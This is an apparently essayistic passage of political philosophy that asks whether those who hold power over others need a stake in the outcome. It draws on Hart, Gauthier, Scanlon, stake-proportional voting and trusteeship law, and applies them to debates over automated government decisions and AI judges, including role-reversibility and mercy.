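The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1955), in *Are There Any Natural Rights?*, offers another way to connect authority with shared burdens. When people restrict their own freedom by following the rules of a joint enterprise, they gain a right that others who benefit should follow the rules too. Philosophers usually call this the principle of fair play. Unlike a promise, the duty need not be taken on voluntarily. Pomona College's *Hart on Natural Rights* explains that Hart justifies the duty because it makes freedom equal again. Someone who benefits from other people's restraint but shows none himself has more freedom than they do.

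This argument counts against rulers who exempt themselves. A legislator who relies on everybody else's taxes and pays none takes advantage of them, whether or not the tax law is good. The argument has much less force against rulers who get nothing from the enterprise. Suppose farmers who share a river agree that each will close his sluice on certain days, and they hire a warden from another valley to enforce the schedule. The warden has no fields and gives up no water, but no farmer can object that she is free riding.

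The warden also has no claim of her own to the farmers' obedience. On Hart's account, they owe it to one another, because they are the ones who have gone without water. So fair play requires the people on whose behalf power is exercised, and anyone else who benefits, to be subject to the rule. An outsider can hold power on their behalf, but she could not start her own enterprise and claim that fairness requires them to obey her.

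Robert Nozick objected in 1974 that people can't acquire duties just by receiving benefits they never asked for. If he is right, the principle covers fewer cases, and a farmer who never wanted the rota may owe nothing. That would weaken the warden's position, but it would do so equally if the warden farmed by the river.

### Bargaining with someone who needs nothing

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is closer to Hobbes than to Kant. Philosophers usually call such theories contractarian, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines contractarianism as the view that moral norms get their force from mutual agreement. Gauthier's bargainers care about their own goals and accept moral limits because everyone does better when everyone accepts them, so what they owe each other depends on what each side has to gain.

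In Gauthier's bargain, each side starts from what it would have without cooperation. The most it can claim is everything that would be left after the other side received its own starting amount. Its relative concession is the share of the possible gain it gives up:

(largest claim − actual share) ÷ (largest claim − starting amount)

The fair agreement makes the largest such concession as small as possible. Suppose a landowner would have 80 units alone, a village would have 10, and together they could produce 120. The landowner can claim at most 110 and the village at most 40. They settle on 95 and 25, so each gives up half of what it might have gained. If the landowner could have made 105 alone, the village would get only 12.5. At 110, there would be no gain to share.

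Gauthier does not let people improve their starting position by making others worse off, so a landowner can't count grain he could seize as part of his. Without some rule like this, the theory would reward threats. In 1955 R. B. Braithwaite worked out how a pianist and a trumpeter in neighbouring rooms should divide their evenings, and gave the trumpeter 26 evenings for every 17 of the pianist's. The trumpeter preferred both of them playing at once to silence, whereas the pianist hated the noise, so the trumpeter had the stronger threat. Rawls replied that people's power to threaten one another is no basis for justice.

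Even with threats excluded, Gauthier's is the contractualist theory that most clearly requires a stake. A ruler with nothing to gain from its subjects has no reason to bargain with them, so neither owes the other anything. But the ruler does not need to share its subjects' vulnerability. The landowner may need the village's labour even though he could never go hungry, and the less he needs it, the better the terms he can get. Gauthier accepted that people who cannot contribute, including some people with severe disabilities, fall outside such a morality. They would have to depend on kindness, like Hume's weak creatures.

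### Who should decide on home care?

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a public scheme that provides help at home with washing, dressing and meals, and all of them are eligible. Either a panel of local residents, all of whom may need the scheme one day, could decide the applications, or an official from abroad who will never be eligible and is guaranteed good care for life. The panel would wrongly refuse 800 people and the official 300. Anyone refused goes without help for a year before they can apply again.

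The official leaves 500 fewer people without care than the panel does, but Scanlon doesn't let people add their complaints together, so that total isn't itself a reason to prefer the official. If the errors fall evenly, though, each applicant's risk of a very bad year is 8% under the panel and 3% under the official. Each applicant can therefore object that the panel raises their own risk by five percentage points.

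The veil of ignorance leads to the same answer. Rawls thought that people choosing principles for a whole society should give special attention to the worst that could happen, partly because they couldn't estimate the odds. Here the worst outcome, a wrongful refusal, is the same under both arrangements, and the odds are known to be better with the official.

How evenly the mistakes are spread matters. If all 300 of the official's mistakes fell on 1,000 applicants who speak the language poorly, each of them would face a 30% risk of a mistake, compared with 8% under the panel. They could reasonably reject the official even though he makes fewer mistakes overall.

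In the case where errors fall evenly, an applicant might still complain about who decided. She might say that a man who will never need this care has no business deciding whether she gets it. For her complaint to count, it must describe a burden on her, since Scanlon does not accept the impersonal merits of an arrangement as grounds for rejecting its rivals. Being judged by someone so safe would be such a burden if it put her in an inferior position. Her complaint must also be about his having nothing at stake. If she would drop it once he had to give reasons, hear appeals and answer to an elected council, she was objecting to his lack of accountability.

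The burden must also be heavy enough. Call the harm of a wrongful refusal *L*, and the harm of being judged by someone with no stake *S*. Every applicant suffers *S* under the official, including those who get their care. Scanlon gives no formula for weighing risks, but if we simply multiply each harm by its probability, an applicant has more reason to object to the official when

0.03*L* + *S* > 0.08*L*, or *S* > 0.05*L*.

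The complaint about who decided therefore wins if it is worse than one-twentieth of a wrongful refusal, or about two and a half weeks without help. That threshold seems high for an applicant who receives a prompt, reasoned and correct decision, and whose only remaining grievance is that the official will never need to apply. People whose country was once ruled by officials sent from abroad might put *S* much higher. But their complaint would be about domination, and making the official eligible for home care would do little to answer it.

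The result also depends on comparing risks. In his 1998 book, Scanlon mostly compared the burdens people end up with, without discounting them for being unlikely. Under that approach, someone wrongly refused by the official has a worse complaint than someone wrongly refused by the panel, because both have lost a year of care but the first has also suffered *S*. This favors the panel however small *S* is, even if the panel would wrongly refuse 5,000 people. Scanlon lets the number of people decide between equally serious complaints, so he could avoid this conclusion by treating these two as equal. The conclusion is still odd enough to be a reason for comparing risks instead, a change Scanlon has said he is open to.

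Some would refuse to weigh the two complaints. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* treats the question of who should have power as prior to the question of how fairly they use it. If that is right, a low error rate can't make up for a lack of authority. But the paper examines consent, public reason and democratic authorisation as possible sources of authority, and the official could have any of these without ever being eligible for care.

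### Where the theories leave the official

Of these theories, only Gauthier's requires people to have something at stake before they can have obligations, and a salary might be enough. Applicants and taxpayers can bargain with one another and hire the official. Although he will never need help getting dressed, he has a reason to keep his side of the agreement because he gains from being paid and loses if they dismiss him.

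Hart and the later Rawls require only the citizens who share the scheme to be subject to the rule. Both philosophers would have grounds to object if local politicians had put themselves on a separate and better scheme while living off everyone else's contributions. But the official takes nothing from the scheme and decides in the citizens' name, so he can keep his job as long as he did not appoint himself.

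The veil of ignorance requires only that the arrangement be justifiable from every position in it, and with these error rates it favors the official. Scanlon also requires only justification, but he leaves open whether living under the decisions of someone with no stake is a burden, and how heavy. If it is a burden, an applicant may have a reasonable objection to the official even though everything he tells her is sincere.

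## Whether power should follow stakes among equals

The official from abroad in the home-care example decides every application and will never need the scheme. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey (2010) argue that power in any decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it, so people with no stake should have no formal power over it. This principle seems to rule the official out. They define a person's stake as how much the choice between the options would affect that person's interests. Strong feelings don't count as a stake, and money counts only as far as it makes a life go better.

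For voting, Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, put the rule as a fraction:

share of the votes = own stake ÷ everyone's stakes added together

Suppose three neighbours have to choose between two designs for a lift in their building. Ana uses a wheelchair and has a stake of 6. Ben pushes a pram and has a stake of 3. Carol has sold her flat and will leave before the work starts, so her stake is 0. If votes are proportional to stakes, Ana gets 6/9 of the votes, Ben gets 3/9 and Carol gets none. If they had one vote each, Carol would decide whenever Ana and Ben disagreed.

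But Ana now wins every disagreement, so Ben's third of the votes gives him no power. Brighouse and Fleurbaey know that shares of votes can differ from real power, especially in small groups. They still apply the principle to votes because they can prove that a majority weighted by stakes always picks the option with the greater total benefit if people vote for their own interests. If Ana and Ben each gain their whole stake when their design wins and nothing when it loses, the weighted vote produces a total benefit of 6. A lottery with odds of two to one in Ana's favor would give Ben real power in proportion to his stake, but the average total benefit would fall to 5.

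Brighouse and Fleurbaey also defend the principle as a way to respect people and let them run their own lives, and on those grounds Ben might reasonably prefer the lottery. The conflict is milder when people vote on many things. Angell and Huseby imagine three people and three proposals, each of which matters a great deal to one person and slightly to the other two. Suppose each person gains 6 from their own proposal and loses 2 from each of the others. Every proposal fails by two to one if votes are equal, but passes by 6 to 4 if votes are weighted, which leaves everyone 2 better off.

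### Who measures the stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey want to measure stakes by a theory of justice, which may give extra weight to people who are badly off. For example, a person's stake could be the change a decision makes to the square root of their well-being. A fall from 100 to 81 would then count the same as a fall from 4 to 1. Angell and Huseby object that a slightly disadvantaged person whom a decision barely touches could have a larger stake than a well-off person whose life plans depend on it. The objection seems to misread the formula, which weighs changes in well-being and not how badly off people were. A fall from 4 to 3.9 would count only about a fortieth as much as a fall from 4 to 1.

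Their other objection is better. People disagree about what justice requires, and a scheme that bases voting power on one answer settles the disagreement before anyone votes. Angell and Huseby's own version doesn't entirely avoid this problem, since somebody has to decide how much a lift matters to Ana, and that person has a great deal of power over the result. Neither Ana nor Ben would want the other to do it, so they might well ask Carol.

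### Everyone affected, or everyone bound

Even without weighted votes, many democratic theorists accept the all-affected principle, on which people should have a say in a decision if and only if it affects their interests. It is hard to say whom this includes, because whom a decision affects depends on which option wins, and that depends partly on who votes. Robert Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, avoided this circularity by counting everyone whom any of the options might affect. He accepted that nearly everyone in the world should therefore have a vote on nearly everything.

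The main rival to the all-affected principle is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to everyone whom the law binds. This includes more people than it seems to, because states now claim to bind a great many foreigners, as Goodin points out in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, a chapter in Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024). For example, they will prosecute someone on the other side of the world for counterfeiting their currency or planning a terrorist attack. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that the all-subjected principle works best as part of the all-affected principle, because being bound by a law is one way of being affected by it.

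The two principles lead to different conclusions about whether citizens who have emigrated should vote. Claudio López-Guerra (2005), in *Should Expatriates Vote?*, argues that democratic ideals count against letting long-term expatriates keep the vote, because the laws they would help to make no longer bind them. He would let people who are away temporarily keep it, since they will come home to those laws. Residents have a reasonable complaint if expatriates who are safe on another continent tip an election towards a government that starts a war.

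One reply is that expatriates often have a good deal at stake. A Canadian who has lived in Paris for twenty years may have a Canadian pension, elderly parents in Quebec and a plan to retire there. The United States taxes its citizens abroad on their income. But this reply is limited, because a general election settles hundreds of questions and the Canadian may have a stake in only a few of them, just as foreigners do. Ruth Rubio-Marín (2006), who spent years arguing for the political inclusion of immigrants where they live, thinks that emigrants have no right to vote from abroad, though states may sometimes let them.

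Another reply is that citizens hold the vote as members of a political community, whether or not its decisions affect them. In *Frank v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada struck down, by five votes to two, a rule that stopped citizens from voting in federal elections after five years abroad. The dissenters, quoted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argued that the right to vote should go with "bearing the burden of Canadian laws". According to Sarah Burton's thesis (2026), courts have overwhelmingly upheld non-resident voting, while democratic theorists have tended to reject it. The political theorist Rainer Bauböck proposes a compromise in which people have a claim to the vote if their lives tie their future well-being to the country's future. That would include the woman in Paris, but probably not her grandchildren if they never live in Canada.

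Strict proportionality would give someone with a smaller stake a fraction of a vote. France does something roughly similar for its citizens abroad, who elect 11 of the 577 members of the National Assembly regardless of turnout. Because stakes come in degrees, a partial say makes more sense than either a full vote or none.

### The judge's missing stake

Suppose the person with a stake of 6 is a tenant facing eviction, the person with a stake of 3 is her landlord, and the person with no stake is the judge. If power were proportional to stakes, the tenant would decide the case and the judge would have no say. Tenants would win nearly all such cases, since losing a home is nearly always worse than losing some rent. But the landlord may be in the right, because people can have a large stake in keeping something that belongs to someone else.

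Brighouse and Fleurbaey apply their principle to every decision, down to whether to scratch one's nose, so they can't reply that it was never meant for courts. But they do say that it rests on a more basic principle, that everyone's interests should be effectively represented in proportion to their stakes. They add that people should represent themselves whenever they can, out of respect for their autonomy. Small children can't, so whoever is most likely to take proper account of a child's interests should hold the child's share of power as trustee. They agree with the philosopher Richard Arneson that a right to power over others is a right to act as "steward" for the people affected.

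On this view, proportionality limits only the power people hold for themselves, so a trustee with no stake does not violate it. Carol was not entitled to use a vote of her own to choose Ana's lift. If Ana and Ben can't agree and ask Carol to decide, she has the same power over the result, but she holds it for them.

The distinction explains Carol's case but does not fully explain the judge's. A trustee who represented the tenant and the landlord in proportion to their stakes would still find for the tenant every time. The judge must therefore be a trustee for a larger group, the citizens who live under tenancy law and need someone to apply it impartially. Their stakes give them a claim to a say in what that law is and how the country chooses its judges, but do not give the parties a claim to a share of the verdict. Proportionality is therefore consistent with the example only as a principle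 about who should control the courts and the law.

The word "trustee" can also be used to excuse unaccountable power. After the First World War, the Covenant of the League of Nations placed former German and Ottoman territories under the "tutelage" of countries such as Britain and France, and called the well-being of their peoples a "sacred trust of civilisation". The inhabitants had not chosen these trustees and could not dismiss them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey have two grounds for objecting: adults who can represent themselves should do so, and expertise does not entitle anyone to represent others. The second is why they reject John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. An expert may know better than other people how to reach a goal, but may not understand their interests or want to advance them.

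### What a trustee owes

The law of private trusts answers this question fairly exactly for property. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. When the landlord refused to renew the lease for the child, the trustee took it for himself. The court made him hand over the lease and its profits, even though the child could not have had it. The rule is deliberately harsh, because a trustee who may keep what the beneficiary can't get has a reason not to try hard for the beneficiary.

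English trustees must also keep accounts, show them to the beneficiaries, and usually pay for losses they cause by breaking the terms of the trust. Under a rule dating from *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), adult beneficiaries who are together entitled to all of the property can agree to end the trust and take the property. Trustees therefore owe loyalty and an account of their actions, and must give the power back when its owners are able to use it and ask for it.

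None of these duties requires the trustee to share the beneficiaries' fortunes. The law is aimed much more at trustees with a private interest than at trustees with no interest. But it does depend on trustees having something to lose, since the threat of paying for losses does little to deter a person with no money. Like the home-care official's salary, the trustee's own money gives them a stake in having done the job properly, because they can be held to account for it.

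Public office fits the model imperfectly. The beneficiaries of a trust fund can read its accounts and agree to end it, but millions of citizens rarely all agree. Elections and appeals take the place of unanimous consent, and they may give a minority little control.

### Demands and answers

An applicant for home care could accept all this and still dislike the position it puts her in. Some philosophers think a relationship of unaccountable power is itself wrong, whatever the ruler decides.

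Stephen Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) begins with someone standing on your foot. You might point out that you are in pain and that pain is bad, which gives anyone who can help a reason to do so. Or you might demand that he get off, which gives him a different kind of reason, one that depends on your authority to make claims on him and his accountability to you. Darwall thinks moral obligations are what people, as equals, have the authority to demand of one another, and he calls taking that authority seriously a form of "recognition respect".

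A colonial governor could be kind to his subjects and still fail this test if he reads their petitions only to find out where they are suffering, because he then treats their complaints as information and not as claims he must answer. Hume's powerless creatures would fare much better under Darwall's theory than under Hume's. As rational beings, they would have the authority to object however weak they were, and we would owe them an answer.

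Darwall requires that a person who receives a demand be able to recognise it as legitimate and hold himself to it. That person doesn't have to be open to the same harm. A man with no feeling in his feet can still understand that he has to get off yours. Darwall does connect being accountable with feeling guilt, so a ruler who could never feel guilty might not be fully accountable in his sense. This would be a reason to want rulers who can feel guilty when people complain, but not a reason to want rulers who could need home care themselves.

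### Power that the ruled cannot check

In his republican theory of freedom, Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree when somebody else has the power to interfere in their lives as he pleases, even if he never does. Pettit calls this condition domination. The usual example is a slave whose kindly master leaves him alone. The slave knows that this could change with the master's mood, so he has to keep the master happy.

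Sharing the same fate does little to cure domination. A ship's captain will drown with his crew if the ship goes down, so he has every reason to navigate well, but he still dominates his sailors if he may flog any of them he likes. The remedy is to give the people under a power control over it. Pettit (2004), in *Two dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, describes democracy as a way of putting public reason in charge, meaning the considerations that everybody accepts as relevant when people debate what to do. These considerations may not settle a question, but they can settle how to decide it fairly, for instance by a vote among representatives or by sending it to an impartial umpire. An umpire with no stake is therefore compatible with freedom, as long as the people who must obey have some control over when she decides and on what grounds.

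Seth Lazar avoids the idea of domination in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022). He thinks that nobody could remove every possibility of domination, and that trying to would be undesirable. He also thinks the idea combines several concerns that are clearer apart: individual freedom, equality in people's relations, and collective self-government. The home-care case supports separating them, because appeals may protect an applicant's freedom from the official's whims without making her his equal.

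### Being somebody's inferior

That last concern is central to Niko Kolodny's *The Pecking Order* (2023). Kolodny argues that much of what people resent about being ruled is being set beneath another person. Differences in power and authority can do this, but they don't always. It helps if the power belongs to an office and ends when the official goes home, if it covers only certain matters, if the official has to answer to the people subject to it, and if everyone has an equal say in who governs. For example, a traffic officer can order a surgeon to stop her car without becoming her superior, partly because his authority covers only traffic and ends with his shift.

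Vulnerability alone does not make rulers the equals of those they rule. A medieval lord could catch the plague from his serfs, but he still ranked above them. Kolodny's account does, however, explain why some exemptions are so offensive. When nobles in eighteenth-century France escaped the main direct tax, the exemption marked their rank. A doctor's immunity to measles does not mark rank, and neither does a legislator's being too old for conscription. On Kolodny's account, the Capitol cleaner has a better complaint against Congress than a conscript has against a seventy-year-old senator, although the senator has less to fear from the law in question.

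This also helps specify *S*, the harm of being judged by someone with no stake. An official from abroad with a narrow job and an elected council above him is hardly the applicants' superior, so *S* is small. It could be much larger where all the officials come from families that never need public care and all the applicants come from families that do. Even if each decision were open to appeal, the applicants could still see that the people deciding come from a different kind of family. The better remedy would be to open the job to people like the applicants, which could mean that some officials had a stake. But the applicants would want this for the sake of equal standing, and an official from their street could satisfy that aim even if she had no stake because she was guaranteed a place in a good care home.

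### Whether a machine can be a superior

In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) propose that governments use automated systems to avoid the need for human discretion. They see this as a fuller version of the rule of law. A claimant whose benefit depends on an official's judgement may have to flatter him. She has no reason to flatter a program that applies a fixed rule, and the program does not outrank her. Sparks and Jayaram conclude that people who object to human domination and hierarchy have strong reasons to support automation, though they recognise that theories of domination and hierarchy can also be read as counting against automation.

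But somebody chose the rule and can change it. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) says that a person's relations with a bot have so far amounted to relations with the people who design or deploy it. If he is right, the claimant has exchanged many minor superiors for a few powerful ones, whom she will never meet. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that AI threatens freedom in the republican sense. It finds less conflict with Sparks and Jayaram than one might expect, since they grant that algorithms could make domination worse. Both sides could agree that a program is better than a capricious clerk if its rule is published and an elected council can amend it, but worse if a minister can secretly adjust it for a million people at once.

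Lazar adds that this simple reduction to the people behind the system may eventually fail for generative AI. A benefits system might set its own rules in ways that nobody chose and nobody can correct. Kolodny's objection would then not apply, because no person would stand above the claimants. Pettit's probably wouldn't apply either, unless the system counted as an agent with a will of its own, since something without a will, such as a flood, can ruin people without dominating them. But Darwall's claimants would still have nobody to make a demand of, and the citizens would be living under rules they could not change, which Rousseau would not have called laws.

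## The argument from role reversal and the AI judge

Most objections to AI judges are about mistakes. A program might misread a statute or repeat the bias in old sentencing records, where a human judge would have noticed the problem. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) thought this objection would weaken as machines improved. They asked whether any reason to keep human judges would remain if machines became more accurate and consistent than people.

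The two law professors answer that whoever judges should be vulnerable to the process of judgment and to its effects. They call this role-reversibility, meaning that judge and judged could have been in each other's place. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. In a democracy citizens govern themselves, so they are jointly responsible for what their courts decide.
2. A judge should therefore be able to say that a verdict applies limits "we" have put on ourselves, and that someone else happens to be answering to them today.
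3. The defendant should be able to say that "we" run this process, and that someone else happens to be running it today.
4. Both statements are true only if each person could have had the other's part.
5. A machine cannot be a defendant, and no defendant could have been the machine. A machine judge therefore makes both statements false, however accurate it is.

Step 4 combines two conditions, and one can hold without the other. A foreigner on trial in an American federal court could never have served on the jury, because only citizens may, but every juror could one day stand trial in the same court. The idea of self-rule also doesn't give the step enough support. The farmers who hired a warden from another valley could truthfully call the water schedule their own, although she had no fields. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that a warden only enforces terms, while a judge has to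 decide what they mean.

They also think that role-reversibility helps decision makers take the gravity of a judgment seriously. Frank Pasquale develops this point in his 2019 review of the article for the online law journal Jotwell, where he argues that courts owe people a hearing before someone who can viscerally feel what prison or the loss of benefits is like. But understanding what a penalty is like is a different requirement from being liable to it. An official with immunity from prosecution may know prison well from ten years of visiting her brother there, and a judge who could be arrested may have no idea what it is like.

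### Monarchs, castes and jurors

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson compare an AI judge with a monarch, or a member of a high caste, who judges the people below. Even if high-caste judges were scrupulous and made fewer mistakes than a mixed bench would, most people would still object that one group always judges the other.

The comparison is persuasive partly because the high-caste judge's exemption marks his rank, as the French nobles' exemption from tax did. A machine is also exempt, but it has no rank. The comparison better fits the people who own or configure the machine, especially if they can arrange never to appear before it.

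The criminal jury is the model case for role-reversibility. Jurors come from the general population, decide a case and go home, rather like Locke's legislators. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that jurors respond to the act of judging as human beings rather than as officials, so a jury trial is a way to acknowledge the burden judgment places on people, even when a judge sitting alone would have reached the same verdict. They claim that this explains some of the jury's main features and is among the best reasons to keep it, but not that juries arose for this reason.

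They admit that existing courts often fail the test, and the jury is an example. Federal juries in the United States exclude foreigners and most people with felony convictions, and most convictions come from guilty pleas, which no jury considers. So the principle is as much a reason to reform today's courts as to keep machines out of them.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson also think role-reversibility has intrinsic value, whether or not it makes decisions more accurate, but that other considerations can outweigh it. Suppose juries would convict 30 innocent people in every 1,000 trials and a machine would convict 2. They could accept the machine here, but the principle doesn't specify how large the gap has to be. In later work they call role-reversibility a "deontic" reason, one based on duty, for keeping certain kinds of judgment human even if machines get better results by every measure. A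 duty can still give way to weightier considerations, and few are weightier than keeping 28 innocent people out of prison.

### Robots in the dock

The test is whether a judge could also be a defendant, not whether the judge is human. An ambassador is human but would fail it, because her immunity means she could not be a defendant in the host country's criminal courts. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson write that the legal system will be ready for robot judges "when it incorporates robo-defendants". This protects them from the charge that they simply prefer their own species.

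The condition is demanding. Switching a robot off after a trial would punish it only if being switched off were bad for it, and whether a machine can be harmed at all is a separate question. The robots would also have to live under much the same law as everyone else. If courts tried robots only for misusing data, a robot judge at a burglary trial could no more be punished for that crime than a program can now. Likewise, humans could fairly judge the robots only if they too could be punished under the law on data.

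### What the ideal is for

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replied that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves substantive ends. Human judges may need it to achieve those ends, but AI judges might achieve them in other ways. Similarly, a hospital requires surgeons to wash their hands to keep wounds clean, but a surgical robot with sterile instruments could keep them clean without handwashing.

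Whether this reply works depends on which purpose role reversal is meant to serve. One purpose in the 2019 article is to make judges take their decisions seriously. If that means paying careful attention to the evidence, a program that never gets tired or bored may do it very well without ever facing trial. If it means feeling the gravity of the decision, a machine without feelings can't do it, but defenders of the argument would then have to explain why the feeling matters when the machine is just as attentive. Another purpose is equality between judge and judged, which a machine could serve because it has no rank, provided that its owners don't gain rank themselves.

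Self-rule is harder to replace. In December 1969 the United States held a military draft lottery by drawing birthdays from a glass jar. The mechanism had nothing at stake, yet citizens could regard the lottery as their own procedure. A legislature could likewise adopt an AI judge as the citizens' own procedure. But the lottery required no judgment, whereas an AI judge would have to decide what counts as reasonable force or a fair price. The more the legislature leaves open, the less citizens can describe the verdicts as limits they put on themselves. Human judges also fill gaps in the law, but they are usually citizens themselves.

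So the dispute over self-rule is about whether role-reversibility is a means to it or a part of it. If it is a means, Ebrahimi Afrouzi is right that something else might achieve self-rule instead, but no substitute is possible if being ruled by people who could change places with us is part of ruling ourselves. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson need this second claim, and their caveat about intrinsic value doesn't establish it. They said that role-reversibility matters even if it adds nothing to accuracy, but it could still matter only as a means to some other end, such as self-rule.

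Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) doesn't support AI judges either. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* describes a monster that predicts, word for word, what a human judge would write, using only patterns in earlier texts. The monster orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. When Tom asks why, the true answer is that certain strings of characters tend to follow others, which is no justification for the order. The monster can also print excellent legal reasons, but it didn't base its decision on them. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks every AI system that works from correlations has the same defect.

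An obvious objection is that human judgments also come from brain processes that aren't reasons. He answers that human reasoning can't be reduced to those processes, while an algorithm can be reduced to the activity of its circuits. Anyone who thinks a machine could reason at a higher level than its own statistics will reject that contrast. Either way, his argument doesn't depend on vulnerability, and he would accept a judge whom nobody could ever harm if that judge decided for good reasons.

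### Mercy

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez published a second article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), in the same journal and on the same day as Ebrahimi Afrouzi's reply to them. They argue that role-reversibility facilitates mercy, that a humane legal system depends on mercy, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. This moves them closer to their critic than they may have intended. If role-reversibility matters because it makes mercy more likely, it is a means to an end, and the remaining disagreement is about whether machines could reach the same end.

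Their reason for thinking they couldn't seems to lie in what mercy is. UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises a lecture Brennan-Marquez gave on the subject in February 2026. Justice concerns what people deserve, whereas mercy is by definition undeserved, so legal rules can't fully explain it. For example, if a statute took six months off the sentence of every first-time thief with a sick child, any such thief would be entitled to the reduction, and the judge would only be applying the law. The summary calls mercy "far harder to automate", which is a weaker claim than saying it can't be automated.

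*The Compassionate Computer Algorithms, Sentencing, and Mercy* (2023) argues that algorithms can incorporate mercy to some extent. Some mercy corrects a punishment that would be disproportionate, such as a prison term for someone whose illness would make it unusually painful, and programmers could write that correction as explicit rules. The chapter's "pure mercy" departs from justice and is unpredictable, and a system would mainly have to learn it from examples.

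Suppose an AI judge learned that human judges sometimes take a year off the sentences of defendants who raised their younger siblings, and did the same about as often. Such a defendant would come home a year early whether a person or the AI sentenced her. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez could say that the AI's sentence involved no mercy, because mercy requires a person to give up a demand he had a right to make. That is a plausible account of the word, but it makes it true almost by definition that an AI can't be merciful. The defendant may not care much that nobody showed her mercy if she still gets out a year early.

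The link between mercy and role reversal is also weaker than the argument requires. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez trace their view back through Seneca, who addressed his treatise on mercy to the emperor Nero, a judge with no court above him. According to Merlin CCC's *Seneca on Clemency, or Mercy* (2023), the treatise begins with how mercy would make Nero more loved and obeyed, and less likely to face plots. Seneca appealed to what Nero had to lose, but not to any chance that Nero might be put on trial. He evidently thought that an absolute ruler could be merciful, although Nero later ordered him to kill himself.

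Jurors who can imagine themselves in the dock may also be lenient for bad reasons. In 1955 an all-white jury in Mississippi took about an hour to acquit two white men of murdering Emmett Till, a black boy of fourteen. Soon afterwards the men told a magazine how they had killed him. The jurors could easily have changed places with the defendants, but not with the boy or his mother. Role-reversibility between judge and defendant does not help a victim whose place the judge could never take.

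Mercy also fits awkwardly with the appeal to self-rule. *Mercy in Context* discusses a defendant whose lawyer asks for a lighter sentence because of her bravery in the army, which has no bearing on her crime. Advocates of mercy such as Martha Nussbaum would take the request seriously. Sceptics such as Dan Markel object that granting it would treat other offenders unequally and deny voters the legitimate results of the democratic process. If verdicts are meant to express limits citizens have set for themselves, a judge who lifts those limits out of fellow feeling overrules them. The best reply is that citizens may choose to leave room for mercy, as they do when a statute allows a sentence of two to ten years, but this covers leniency only within that range.

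### Bearing the weight of a decision

In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), the philosopher Christine Susienka argues that a defendant loses something even if a machine imposes exactly the sentence a good judge would have chosen. Her argument applies to high-stakes decisions by people who already have duties to those affected, such as judges and doctors. It combines claims about respect, vulnerability, and what happens to people who hand over their decisions.

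The central claim is about respect. Susienka uses Darwall's term "recognition respect" for the respect people can claim simply as human moral agents. A judge who sends someone to prison for life shows this respect by endorsing the sentence for that particular person, knowing what it will do to that person's life. She calls this bearing the moral weight, and someone who reads out a program's sentence does not do it. Bearing the weight goes beyond being accountable for mistakes, because the judge has to do it even when the sentence is correct.

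This requirement is easier to meet than role-reversibility. The official from abroad in the home-care example could meet it by studying an applicant's file, making up his own mind and telling the applicant his decision. He could do so although he will never need care, whereas a program that reached the same decision could not. Susienka's argument therefore gives applicants an objection to the program that doesn't apply to the official.

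Susienka gives shared vulnerability a supporting role. She says it can give rise to compassion, and that vulnerability, embodiment and self-consciousness help people make genuine moral judgments and communicate respect authentically. On this view, a person could still feel compassion for suffering she will never undergo. But Susienka would not necessarily accept a robot judge once robots could stand trial. Even if a machine could bear the weight of a decision, she doubts that people should pass the responsibility to something that lacks the obligations they have to one another.

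Susienka adds that people deserve a judgment about their own case, not a report on others who resemble them, and that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. This goes too far, because a human judge also relies on a generalisation when she assumes that a defendant with a job and small children will turn up for trial, and she would be foolish to ignore it. Susienka's better point is that a judge can ask whether the generalisation fits this defendant.

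Susienka fears that people will lose their sense of "effective responsibility" for their society if machines decide for them. She takes from John Dewey the idea that democracy depends on that sense. The claim about loss also concerns judges, because those who have to apply a law to particular people keep asking whether it is a good one. A judge who has imposed the same mandatory sentence forty times may be the person who finally tells the legislature that it is too harsh.

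Susienka describes this loss as a threat to the dignity of the people who hand decisions over. Tamez and Symons distinguish the dignity that judges have as human beings, which nothing can diminish, from the dignity of their office, which can grow or shrink. Susienka's claim is easier to defend if it is about the office. Even then, courts don't exist for the benefit of judges, and a less dignified judiciary would be a small loss if it meant fewer wrongful convictions. Losing people who know how to question a bad law would be more serious.

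Susienka concedes that someone who has suffered biased treatment, in a country with a history of applying its laws unfairly, might prefer an AI judge, and she doesn't think we should prevent them from having one. This fits her claim about respect, because a defendant can give up what the court owes her. It fits less well with her claim about loss, because one defendant can't waive what judges and citizens would lose if thousands of others made the same choice. A defendant who avoids a prejudiced judge may also be giving up very little, since that judge would give her no recognition anyway.

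Susienka infers from this that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and she would leave it to public debate to identify which ones. She counts the legal scholar Aziz Huq among the right's advocates, but in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) he found no general justification for it and preferred a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. The right also would not guarantee the recognition that Susienka's argument requires, since a magistrate who sets bail in two minutes without looking up gives the defendant hardly any recognition but still makes a human decision.

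### Judges who could not change places

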